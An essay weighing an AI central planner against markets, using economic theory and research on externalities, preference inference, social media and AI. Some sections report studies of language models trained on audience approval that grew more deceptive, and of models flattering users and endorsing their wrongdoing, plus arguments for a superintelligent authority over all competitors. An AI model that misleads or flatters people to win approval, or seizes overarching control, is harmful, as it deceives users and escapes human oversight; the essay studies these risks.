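A shared project that needs everyone's agreement gets harder to arrange as the number of people grows. Suppose a town of 10,000 people is considering a flood wall that costs 20,000, or 2 per person. Each resident is equally likely to value the wall at 5 or at 1, and only that resident knows which. The total benefit is about 30,000, so the town should build the wall.

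A resident who values the wall at 1 will agree to pay at most 1. A resident who values it at 5 can claim to value it at 1, and in a town this size her answer hardly affects whether the wall gets built, so she will also refuse to pay much more than 1. The town can therefore raise only a little over 10,000, which is too little to build the wall.

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved under very mild conditions that if everyone must agree to a project and their values for it are private and independent, the probability that the group approves a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile. AI agents that bargained on people's behalf would face the same obstacle if each person could refuse.

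### What a planner would have to change

Myerson uses a result called the *revelation principle* to explain why a trusted planner could not do better than haggling or a town meeting. However people would lie and disobey in a given institution, a mediator could ask everyone for the truth in confidence, work out what they would have done in that institution, and recommend the same result. Nobody would gain by lying to the mediator, because anyone who did could also have gained by behaving differently in the original institution. So an honest central procedure can achieve whatever any institution can. This means that if no honest central procedure can get every worthwhile piano sold, no market or planner can either.

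The planner therefore has to change the conditions, for example by making people take part. It can charge every resident 2 and build the wall, in which case residents who value the wall at 1 lose 1 each. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that a procedure can elicit honest reports, produce an efficient outcome and finance itself if some people may expect to lose by it. Such compulsion does not require an AI planner, since governments in market economies routinely tax people to pay for flood walls.

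The planner could instead subsidise the trade. If Ben reports a higher value than Ana, he pays the value she reported and she receives the value he reported. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both tell the truth and every worthwhile trade happens. But the planner has to cover the difference between the two values, which averages 1/6 and equals the entire gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough. The money would probably come from taxes that people cannot refuse.

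Changing who owns things can also help. In one of Myerson's examples, an object is worth 0 or 80 to one person and 20 or 100 to another. If the first person owns it, a worthwhile trade fails at least one time in twelve under any procedure. If the second owns it, every worthwhile trade happens at a posted price of 50. A planner could assign property to make such trades easier, but taking it from its present owners would be another form of compulsion.

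### Reading values from behaviour

AI offers another solution if it can learn how much people value things without asking them. In Gresik and Satterthwaite's illustration, an object is worth 48 to the seller and 52 to the buyer. A mediator who knows both values can propose a price of 50, and both will accept. Similarly, the planner could fund the flood wall by charging 4 to residents who value it at 5 and 0.5 to those who value it at 1. This would raise more than enough money, and everyone would consent.

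The AI wouldn't need to know exact values. Suppose it could tell only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 each person's value for the piano falls in. If Ben's tenth is above Ana's, a price between the two always works. A problem arises only when both values are in the same tenth, which happens one time in ten, and the possible gain from a trade is then a tenth as large. The loss therefore falls from 15.6 per cent of the possible gains to about 0.16 per cent. An auction site in a market could use the same AI, so this improves both systems.

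The calculation assumes that people cannot influence what the AI infers. Suppose a planner gives flats with gardens to the people who spend most time in parks. Park visits are good evidence of who wants a garden until people find out about the rule. Ben finds parks dull, but a garden is worth 30 to him. If an afternoon in the park is as bad for him as losing 2, he would sit through up to 15 of them to get a garden. The visits may still show roughly who wants a garden most, because people who care less will give up sooner. But nobody benefits from Ben's afternoons in the park, whereas if he paid money for the garden, somebody else could spend it.

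People already change their behaviour to influence algorithms, even when little is at stake. In an experiment with a music player, Sarah Cen and colleagues (2024) told some participants that the recommendation algorithm mainly watched their likes and dislikes, and told others that it watched how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Nearly half of the participants said they adjusted their behaviour for algorithms in everyday life, and some ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many of them. People would presumably try much harder to influence an algorithm that allocated flats or operations than one that recommended songs.

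Behaviour that people can easily change is another kind of report, so the impossibility results apply to it too. The planner can escape them only by using signals that are hard to fake, such as a quickened pulse or private messages written before anyone knew the planner would read them. Its advantage would therefore depend on the most intrusive kinds of surveillance.

Losing privacy can do more than embarrass people. A buyer who can hide that an object is worth 52 to her may get it for 50. A seller who knew her value could charge 52 and leave her with no gain from the trade, so privacy helps secure her share. People may also stop doing harmless things when they think someone is watching. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013.

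Computer scientists have a partial remedy called *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to a calculation so that one person's data can barely change the result. Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar pointed out in 2007 that this also leaves people with little to gain by lying, much as in a large market. A planner could use it to decide how many pianos to make, but it is little use for deciding whether Ben should get Ana's piano, because that decision has to depend on Ben's data.

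Inferences will also be wrong sometimes. Hadfield and Koh argue that these mistakes need not distort prices in large markets if the errors are independent and average out. A planner that used one model for everyone would tend to make the same mistakes about many people, and so would a market where most shoppers relied on the same model.

### Effort when people own nothing

Even if people answer honestly, a planner needs them to work well where it cannot see them. In Myerson's example, a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. With a diligent manager, it succeeds half the time, for an expected profit of 20. A manager who abuses his position gets private benefits worth 30, but the chance of success falls to a quarter, and the project is no longer worth its cost.

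Diligence raises the manager's chance of success by 25 percentage points, so he will give up the 30 only if success leaves him at least 120 better off than failure. If he owns nothing, the planner cannot take anything from him when the project fails, so it has to pay him 120 when the project succeeds. That payment averages 60, which turns the expected profit of 20 into a loss of 40. If he can put up property worth 40 or more, the loss disappears. The planner could instead threaten to punish him for failure, but a manager who owned nothing would refuse such a job unless forced to take it. Myerson suggests that Soviet industrialisation may therefore have required either a privileged class of managers or forced labour.

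This depends heavily on the numbers in the example. If an AI system monitored the accounts so closely that abuse was worth only 5 to the manager, the planner would need to pay 20 for success, or 10 on average, and would keep a profit of 10 without asking the manager for any property. With these numbers, the planner can afford a manager who owns nothing if abuse is worth less than 10. Better monitoring therefore weakens the case for private ownership, though with some further loss of privacy.

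Myerson also found a case that favours the planner. Suppose a project's success depends on the manager's talent, which only he knows, and not on his effort. A state that pays managers an ordinary salary gives the incompetent no reason to claim to be talented. In a market, competition among investors leaves the profits to entrepreneurs, so the incompetent gain by pretending to be talented. Myerson assumes that running the project brings no other rewards, but in practice an incompetent manager might want the status.

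Most people under a planner would not be managers, and being unable to own a factory would change little for people who own none today. A planner could still pay them more for better work, and many people also care about promotion, their colleagues' respect or the work itself. Getting people to invest in skills is harder, because someone who spends three years learning a trade needs to believe that the planner won't then raise her targets and cut her pay. Employers in markets also do this, and factory workers on piece rates have often worked slowly to avoid a pay cut, but in a market a skilled worker can move to another employer.

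Much of this would matter less if AI did most of the work. Hadfield and Koh observe that most people dislike work, while developers could in principle design AI agents not to shirk. This assumes the agents have the goals their designers intended. If they do, Myerson's project would need neither a bonus nor collateral, whether a planner or a private firm ran it. A government could also tax and redistribute much more without discouraging work, so incomes could be more equal under either markets or planning.

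Even in a society with equal incomes and no jobs, people would have reasons to misstate what they want. For example, someone who wants a ground-floor flat would gain from saying she has a bad back, whether or not it's true. Even with AI doing the work, the planner would still have to choose between believing everyone, charging for ground-floor flats, and examining her back.

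## Harm to third parties and destructive competition

When a factory burns cheap coal, its owner and customers share the savings and the people downwind breathe the smoke. The first welfare theorem assumes there are no such externalities. An AI planner that gave weight to everyone's welfare would account for the harm from the smoke even if nobody complained or sued. This ability is probably the strongest argument for central control, especially where a firm that avoids such harm loses business to firms that don't.

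### Harm that has no price

Externalities are harder to deal with when they affect more people or take longer to appear. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, the economist James Miller starts with a noisy bakery that has few neighbours. It can offer them money or free bread, and those who mind the noise most can move away. A bakery that pollutes a whole city's air cannot negotiate with everyone, but a government can measure the air and set rules, which Miller thinks governments in rich countries have done well. Pollution that spreads around the world requires agreement among governments. Politicians also gain little by preventing damage that will come decades later. A homeowner, by contrast, has a reason to mend a failing roof even if he plans to sell, because buyers will pay more for a sound house.

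Customers rarely solve the problem themselves. Buying one loaf from a clean bakery makes almost no difference to the pollution, so people buy the cheaper loaf even if they would all prefer every bakery to be clean.

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) concluded in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that externalities are nearly everywhere, rather than exceptions in an economy that otherwise works as the theorem describes. In an ideal market, one person's purchases can change a price without reducing efficiency. If Ana buys more bread and its price rises, other buyers lose what the sellers gain. But when traders lack information or cannot insure against some risks, the effects of people's choices on each other no longer cancel out this way.

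Suppose all drivers have accident insurance, and insurers cannot see how much anyone drinks. For each driver, one more drink a week is worth 1 more than its price, but it adds 3 to his expected claims. The insurer spreads this cost over all its customers, so his own premium hardly changes and he has the drink. Every driver does the same, so all premiums rise by 3. If the government taxed drinks at 2 each and returned the money equally, drivers would give up the extra drink and each would be better off by 2. The government would not need to know who drinks, because it could collect the tax from shops.

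Greenwald and Stiglitz found that when information is imperfect, there is almost always some tax that would help some people and hurt nobody. Economists say that such a market is not constrained Pareto efficient, because a government that knew no more than the traders could still improve on it. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (Stiglitz 1991) reassesses both welfare theorems in light of this result. Greenwald and Stiglitz's result doesn't establish how large the gains are or whether real governments would choose the right taxes. It compares markets with and without such taxes, so it is a better argument for taxing some activities than for replacing owners with a planner.

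### Competition that costs everyone

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described how competition can destroy things that all the competitors value. One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 competing fish farms, each of which would make $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's monthly profit by $1, so with 1,000 farms nobody makes anything. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every farm used one, each would make $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. Every owner has the same incentive whatever the others do, so they all switch off their filters and make nothing again.

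Alexander saw this pattern in arms races, falling wages and many other cases. Competitors who sacrifice something they value get ahead, and the others have to do the same or fail. Eventually all the remaining competitors have made the sacrifice and none of them has an advantage.

He listed four things that have kept such races from going further. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough that nobody has to compete hard. Bodies have limits, such as the need for sleep. Firms and politicians usually have to please customers and voters. People can coordinate, for example by passing laws. He expected technology to weaken all of these except coordination.

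### Language models that learn to win

The need to please customers protects them only if what pleases them is also good for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training language models to win people over. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, each chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the messages that the majority chose. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

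After training with comments, the models beat their untrained versions in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of contests. Another model compared each message with its source and flagged problems.

| Percentage of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist campaign statements | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
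| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation reported in the paper's abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts.

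Not all of the nine increases held up when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by nearly a fifth on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. In a separate test, real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that the training made the descriptions more persuasive, but not that the false claims were the reason.

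The simulated customers also could not return the watch case, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrications. But companies have much more money at stake than two researchers and can train their models for much longer. The models in the experiment learned from approval, so a planner trained to win citizens' approval could learn to mislead them too.

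### The race to build AI

Miller thinks AI development combines everything that makes an externality hard to deal with. The possible harm is worldwide, disputed and may come late, while the profits arrive immediately. An AI company that slows down risks falling behind, and if a worried researcher resigns, the company hires somebody else. He argues that people in the industry might keep racing even if they all recognised the danger and would accept much less wealth to reduce it.

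Whether they would depends on what each company believes. Suppose two companies can each develop AI quickly or carefully. If only one hurries, it takes business worth 40 from the other, but if both hurry, neither gains any. Each company that hurries adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which both companies' leaders would count as a loss of 500. Hurrying then gains a company 40 in business and adds 25 to its expected loss from a catastrophe. So both companies hurry, their gains cancel out, and each is 50 worse off than if both had been careful.

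If the leaders counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 800, each would be careful whatever the other did. But a company that thought it was adding only 1 percentage point to the risk would still hurry. A company that considered itself safer than its rival might even believe that winning would reduce the danger. These calculations also leave out the harm to everyone else. A reader of *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* noted that Miller's excuse for staying in the industry suits an ordinary employee better than a chief executive, who has far more control over what the company does.

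Miller tentatively suggests letting AI companies collude. Adam Smith complained that people in the same trade rarely meet without conspiring to raise prices, and Miller hopes a similar conspiracy could slow the race. He admits that the companies might become dangerously powerful. Another reader objected that each company would have a strong incentive to break the agreement.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a more open kind of coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that month that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to do the same. According to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that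 an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company can probably admit evaluators without falling far behind, but slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage against its competitors.

### One authority above the competitors

An AI planner that ran the lake would install all 1,000 filters. They would cost 300,000 a month and prevent 1,000,000 in damage, and no farm would have a rival to undercut it. This doesn't require much intelligence. A single company that bought every farm would do the same. A government could order the owners to use filters. But governments also compete for investment and military advantage, and there is no government above them.

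Alexander therefore proposed putting a superintelligent AI in authority over everyone. This "Gardener" would share human values and be strong enough to stop any competition that would destroy those values. Bostrom had made a similar argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which minds that devote no resources to play, art or even consciousness outcompete all the others, and argued that only a "singleton", a single highest authority, could reliably prevent this. He later added that a singleton could avoid arms races, but that if it went wrong, so would the whole civilisation.

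The argument is strong if competition will eventually destroy most of what people value and only a single authority can stop it. But the Gardener would have to be a product of the competition it is supposed to end. If competition makes companies careless, the most careless one may well build superintelligence first, and its system is less likely to share human values. If the companies manage to cooperate long enough to build it carefully, they will have shown that competitors can restrain themselves without a Gardener. Alexander could reply that it is easier for a few companies to cooperate for a few years than for everyone to cooperate forever.

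### Bargaining over a filter

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase questioned whether externalities need a central authority. Suppose a factory's smoke does 150 of harm to one neighbour, and a filter that stops the smoke costs 60. Installing it creates a net gain of 90. If the law allows the smoke, the neighbour can pay the factory between 60 and 150 to install the filter. If the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the factory will install it at its own expense, because the neighbour would want at least 150 to accept the smoke. The law determines who pays, but the factory installs the filter either way.

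This changes when deals are expensive. The two sides have to agree on terms, write a contract and check that the filter stays on. Suppose the law allows the smoke. If these transaction costs are 100, they exceed the gain of 90, so nobody makes the deal. If they are 5, the two sides have 85 to share.

AI agents could make deals much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect them to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. Goldstein and Salib regard externalities as failures of bargaining and expect them to become less of a problem as AI makes it cheaper to verify quality, detect fraud and monitor agreements. They add that few harms affect everyone, so a larger population need not make externalities worse. Car crashes and noise are local, but climate change and the dangers of AI could affect everyone, and Miller worries about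 harms of this kind.

The most detailed proposal is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel lorries for using their street, and a lorry's agent would compare the charge with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed to reach the hospital, all the agents would drop their prices to let her through. Obadia (2026) describes a similar world in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency. It has many agents, each holding its owner's private information, rather than a single all-knowing AI.

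Making deals easier to arrange can also create new externalities. Shahidi and colleagues point out that if AI makes applying for jobs almost effortless, applicants may flood employers with applications, and employers will find it harder to pick the right person. An application letter used to show that the applicant was serious because it took time to write. Some websites now face a similar flood of visits from AI agents, and the internet company Cloudflare has begun to let websites charge for each visit. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that only evidence can settle whether people will be better off overall.

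The agents could also bargain too hard. Hadfield and Koh note that people often do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are. Suppose the neighbour tells his agent to pay no more than 80 for the filter, and the factory tells its agent to accept no less than 130. Together they have ruled out every deal between 60 and 150, though each might have got a better price from a more flexible opponent.

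### When 150 households share the harm

Suppose the smoke does 1 of harm to each of 150 households instead of 150 to one neighbour. The filter still costs 60 and is worth 150. Assume also that the law allows the smoke, that bargaining costs nothing and that everyone knows these figures. If 100 households form a club to buy the filter, each member pays 0.6 and has a net gain of 0.4, while each household outside the club pays nothing and gains 1.

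A member who leaves will still get clean air, because the other 99 can buy the filter for about 0.61 each and still gain from it. Every member has the same reason to leave until only 60 remain, when each would pay 1 for a benefit of 1. Households may therefore all wait for others to join, and the factory may never get its filter. The economists Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson made a similar argument against Coase in 2000. Making bargaining easier does not help, because a household can gain by not bargaining.

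The households could instead agree to buy the filter only if all 150 join. Each would then know that refusing meant more smoke. But if one household refused, the other 149 would still gain by buying the filter, so it might not believe that they would hold back. AI agents might solve this problem if they could prove that they would keep to the agreement. Even then, a household could claim that the smoke hardly bothered it, and the deal could fail as the flood wall did.

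Krier's *bargaining clubs* address the opposite situation, in which residents hold the right and any of them can block a deal. Each member privately states the least they would accept, and software combines the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, every member receives the same price. Krier argues that members will answer honestly, because overstating their minimum doesn't raise their payment and may prevent the deal.

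This is doubtful when some people have much more to lose than others. Suppose the 150 households have a right to clean air and the filter now costs 200. The smoke does harm worth 1 to each of 149 households and 20 to the other, a family with an asthmatic child. The total harm is 169, so compensating them all would be cheaper for the factory than installing the filter. But if the club shares 169 equally, each household gets about 1.13 and the family is still nearly 19 worse off. A common price of 20 would satisfy the family, but it would cost the factory 3,000. The club could pay each household the amount it asked for, but then households would have a reason to exaggerate their harm.

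Krier suggests taxing the values people declare, to discourage exaggeration. Someone who claims that a property is worth 10 million to block a building project would pay tax on 10 million. But the tax would also fall on honest people who have a lot to lose. At 10 per cent a year, the family with the asthmatic child would pay 2 every year for declaring its true loss.

The tax also makes an honest declaration the owner's best choice only when its rate equals the yearly chance of a sale at that price. Suppose the tax is 10 per cent a year and the chance of a sale at the honest price is 2 per cent. Raising the declared price slightly above the true value then adds 0.02 per extra unit to the owner's expected gain from a sale, but 0.10 to the tax, so the owner does better to declare less than the true value. If the tax were below 2 per cent, the owner would do better to declare more. To keep people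 honest, someone would have to estimate the chance of a sale for each kind of property and set the rate to match.

Krier also wants AI agents to represent people who don't know what they are losing, such as those who would have lived in homes that residents blocked. A group that vetoes a project would have to compensate the people who lost out. But somebody has to calculate the loss and force the group to pay, which voluntary clubs cannot do. A reader who commented on the essay at Cosmos Institute, its publisher, worried that people with more powerful agents could cheat the payment system.

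In Krier's system, the state still defines property rights and enforces contracts, and people vote with equal weight on some local questions. The state also bans risks that no price can cover, such as making a dangerous pathogen. His proposal is therefore more convincing for lorries and noise than for the AI race, where he would rely on governments, none of which has authority over all the companies.

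### A tax on harm

An AI planner could order the factory to install a filter without bargaining. To do this well, it would need to know how much harm the pollution does and how much the filter costs. Households would have a reason to exaggerate the harm if someone else paid for the filter, and the factory would have a reason to exaggerate the cost. The planner would also have to compare a child's asthma with a shortage of steel, and the result would depend on its welfare weights. It would then have to apply that result to its own steelworks.

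A planner with authority over everyone involved will not necessarily do this. Soviet planners controlled both the cotton farms and the fisheries around the Aral Sea, and they diverted so much river water to cotton that most of the sea eventually dried up. A planner for one country might also ignore smoke that drifts abroad, unless its goal included foreigners' interests.

A middle course is a Pigouvian tax, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. It charges polluters an amount equal to the harm they do. Suppose three factories each do harm worth 150, and filters would cost them 60, 120 and 200.

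| Policy | Filters installed | Harm prevented | Cost of filters | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every factory must install a filter | 3 | 450 | 380 | 70 |
| Tax of 150 on unfiltered smoke | 2 | 300 | 180 | 120 |

With the tax, the factories that can install a filter for 60 or 120 do so, and the factory that would need to spend 200 pays the tax instead. A planner with perfect information would choose the same two filters. But the tax office only has to estimate the harm, not the cost of each filter, so the factories have nothing to gain by lying about their costs.

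AI could help with this estimate by combining air sensors, weather models and health records. Goldstein and Salib expect that externalities will become much easier to measure and that such taxes will therefore work better. But if the system estimated the harm at 50 instead of 150, no factory would install a filter. If it estimated 250, all three would, and one would spend 200 to prevent 150 of harm. The system would do one part of a planner's job, deciding how much the harm counts, while owners made the other decisions. Better measurement might also make it practical to levy the many small taxes that Greenwald and Stiglitz's result calls for.

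In 1974 Martin Weitzman showed that a fixed limit is safer than a tax when harm rises steeply beyond some point, because a tax that is slightly too low can allow a disaster. That favours limits for the most dangerous AI systems. A tax or limit in only one country gives companies a reason to move elsewhere, so governments would have to agree on it. Each would be tempted to let the others bear the cost, as the fish farmers did.

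## What people buy and what is good for them

A tax on smoke makes prices reflect harm to other people, but it doesn't help a customer whose own purchases leave him worse off. Suppose Ben watches short videos on his phone for two hours every evening. In a survey, he says he would like to watch for half an hour. If he knew how much sleep he loses by watching, he would want to stop by nine o'clock. If he thought calmly about his life for a week, he might decide to spend his evenings learning the piano.

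These are four different kinds of preference. Ben's revealed preference is the two hours he watches, and his stated preference is the half hour he asks for. His informed preference, which is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts, is to stop by nine. His ideal preference, which is what he would want if he also reasoned well and was free of habits he regrets, is the piano.

Markets respond mainly to revealed preferences. A video company that earns money for each minute Ben watches has reason to use his survey answer only if it helps predict what he will do. Companies also sell medical advice, product reviews and apps that lock a phone at nine, which help people act on their informed and ideal preferences. But Ben has to choose to buy them, and the company that sells the lock competes with the video company. Designers could build an AI planner to serve any of the four kinds of preference,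 so they would have to pick one.

### Serving what people would want

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. If he understood his condition, he would want to drink clear fluids instead. A shop would sell him the milk, whereas a planner that served informed preferences would offer him water.

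In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A from his volition, which is to have the diamond.

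The AI would extrapolate people's wishes by predicting how they would develop as people learned more, reasoned further and lived together longer. It would then act where different people's extrapolated wishes cohere, or agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky wanted it to hold back where the prediction was very uncertain, where people's wishes contradicted each other, or where the result was so far from their present views that they could hardly understand it. He soon regarded the document as outdated, and later described the goal as suitable only for a system that its builders were already very confident they could align.

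This resembles the partial ranking in Korinek and Balwit's definition of social alignment, except that it relies on people agreeing more once they are wiser, and nobody knows whether they would. Better information might settle an argument about whether a railway will pay for itself, but people who agree about all the facts can still disagree about whether the railway matters more than a hospital. Nobody can check the AI's prediction of what wiser people would want either, because those people are hypothetical.

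### Why a list of preferences may not be enough

Yudkowsky proposes improving people's preferences before serving them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a complete list of someone's preferences would poorly describe what they value.

Part of the difficulty is inferring preferences from behaviour. AI researchers commonly assume that a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to

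e^(βU),

where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better for them. Suppose Ben values an evening of videos at 1 and a book at 0, and his β is 1. He will then choose the videos 73 per cent of the time. But someone who values the book at 1 and the videos at 0 would do exactly the same if his β were −1, meaning that he tends to choose what he likes less. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that preferring simpler explanations does not reliably rule out such absurd ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A choice made after long thought would then count for more than a late-night click.

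Some choices may also be impossible to represent with a utility function. In one of their examples, a person can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may find neither option better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra 100 a year in the second country would make her prefer it, yet she would probably still be unable to decide. A utility function cannot represent this, because it requires one option to be better or the two to be equal. In a market, she at least makes this choice herself. A planner that used a single score would have to decide for her how much income her freedom is worth.

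Preferences also leave out people's reasons. Suppose a planner knows that Ben prefers a piano to a guitar, but has run out of pianos. An electronic keyboard might do if he likes the sound, but it might not if he wants a piano because his grandmother played one. To predict what he would accept, the planner needs to understand values such as beauty, loyalty or health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from these values as they go along.

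"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that developers should stop trying to align one powerful AI with the preferences of all humanity. It recommends many AI systems, each following standards for its role that the people affected have agreed on, much as a doctor or a judge does. This is a good argument against a planner that adds up preference scores, but it doesn't rule out central allocation. Many countries allocate donor organs centrally under published rules about urgency, medical benefit and waiting time, without asking how much each patient wants to live. A planner could follow rules like these for organs or school places. It is much harder to imagine rules for dividing up a country's steel that everyone would accept.

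### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

Social media offers some of the best evidence on the gap between revealed and stated preferences. Twitter (now X) used to rank posts by how likely it predicted a user was to reply, repost, linger and so on. Users spent more time on the site with this ranking than when they saw the newest posts first.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

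The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the newest-first list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation here measures how much the tweets in the newest-first list varied.) Participants still liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people said they wanted, except in politics.

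Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was happier, less angry and less partisan. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side, and it contained about as much hostility towards that side as the algorithm's list. The researchers could reduce the hostility by breaking ties in favour of tweets without it. The participants had not asked for this rule, which came from the researchers' own view of what is good for public debate.

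The study covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. An earlier experiment that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months found no significant effect on how hostile users felt towards their opponents. But the basic mismatch does not seem limited to 2023. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users and describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

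### Paying to be rid of an app

Ben could in principle fix his own evenings by watching less. That is harder if he uses an app mainly because everyone else does. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students, using real money and a payment rule that made honest answers the best choice. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and then how much if the other participants at their university had also been asked to leave for money. Finally, they asked whether each student would want all the participants, including themselves, to leave. The researchers said they would carry out this last option if they could recruit two thirds of the students at the university.

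| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if the others are leaving too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

The usual way of valuing a product uses only the first row and would conclude that TikTok benefits its users by $55 each. But that figure compares using TikTok with being the only one left out. If we count a world without TikTok as 0, the average user is at −24 in the present world, and the payment needed to leave alone is

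value of using it − value of being left out = 55.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) estimates what TikTok is worth to students. If having no one on TikTok counts as $0, then using it while others do is worth −$24 to the average student who uses it, and being left out is worth an implied −$79. These students therefore stay on TikTok, on average, even though they would be better off if everyone left. When the study included students who didn't use TikTok, the average amount that students would pay for everyone to leave rose from $24 to $43.

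The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which do little harm to people who don't use them, to check whether the students just disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. The students clearly wanted to keep the map apps. A bigger weakness is that only 57 per cent of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the study. People who enjoy an app most may have been less willing to join.

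It is also unclear how much closing one app would help. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which more than 800 students at the University of Chicago limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they cut, they spent 8.6 minutes more on other social apps. The study had no randomised control group, and Bursztyn founded and runs NOMO, a company that supplied data for it. Still, the result suggests that students who leave one app together may become trapped in another.

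This is an externality like the waste in the fish farmers' lake, and a planner would not automatically handle it better than a market. If the planner learned what people want by watching each person choose separately, it would conclude that students love TikTok. It would have to ask students what they want everyone to do. A government can also ask that, and it can then tax or restrict an app without planning the rest of the economy.

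### AI trained on approval

People may prefer flattery to good advice, including when they compare answers to help train a language model. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its users *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than the advisers did. When given internet forum posts whose readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models supported the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

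In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a franker model. Those who used the sycophantic model became about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. The researchers tested GPT-4o and other models that companies have since replaced, so newer models may flatter less. But the participants probably still like flattery, which gives companies a reason to keep supplying it.

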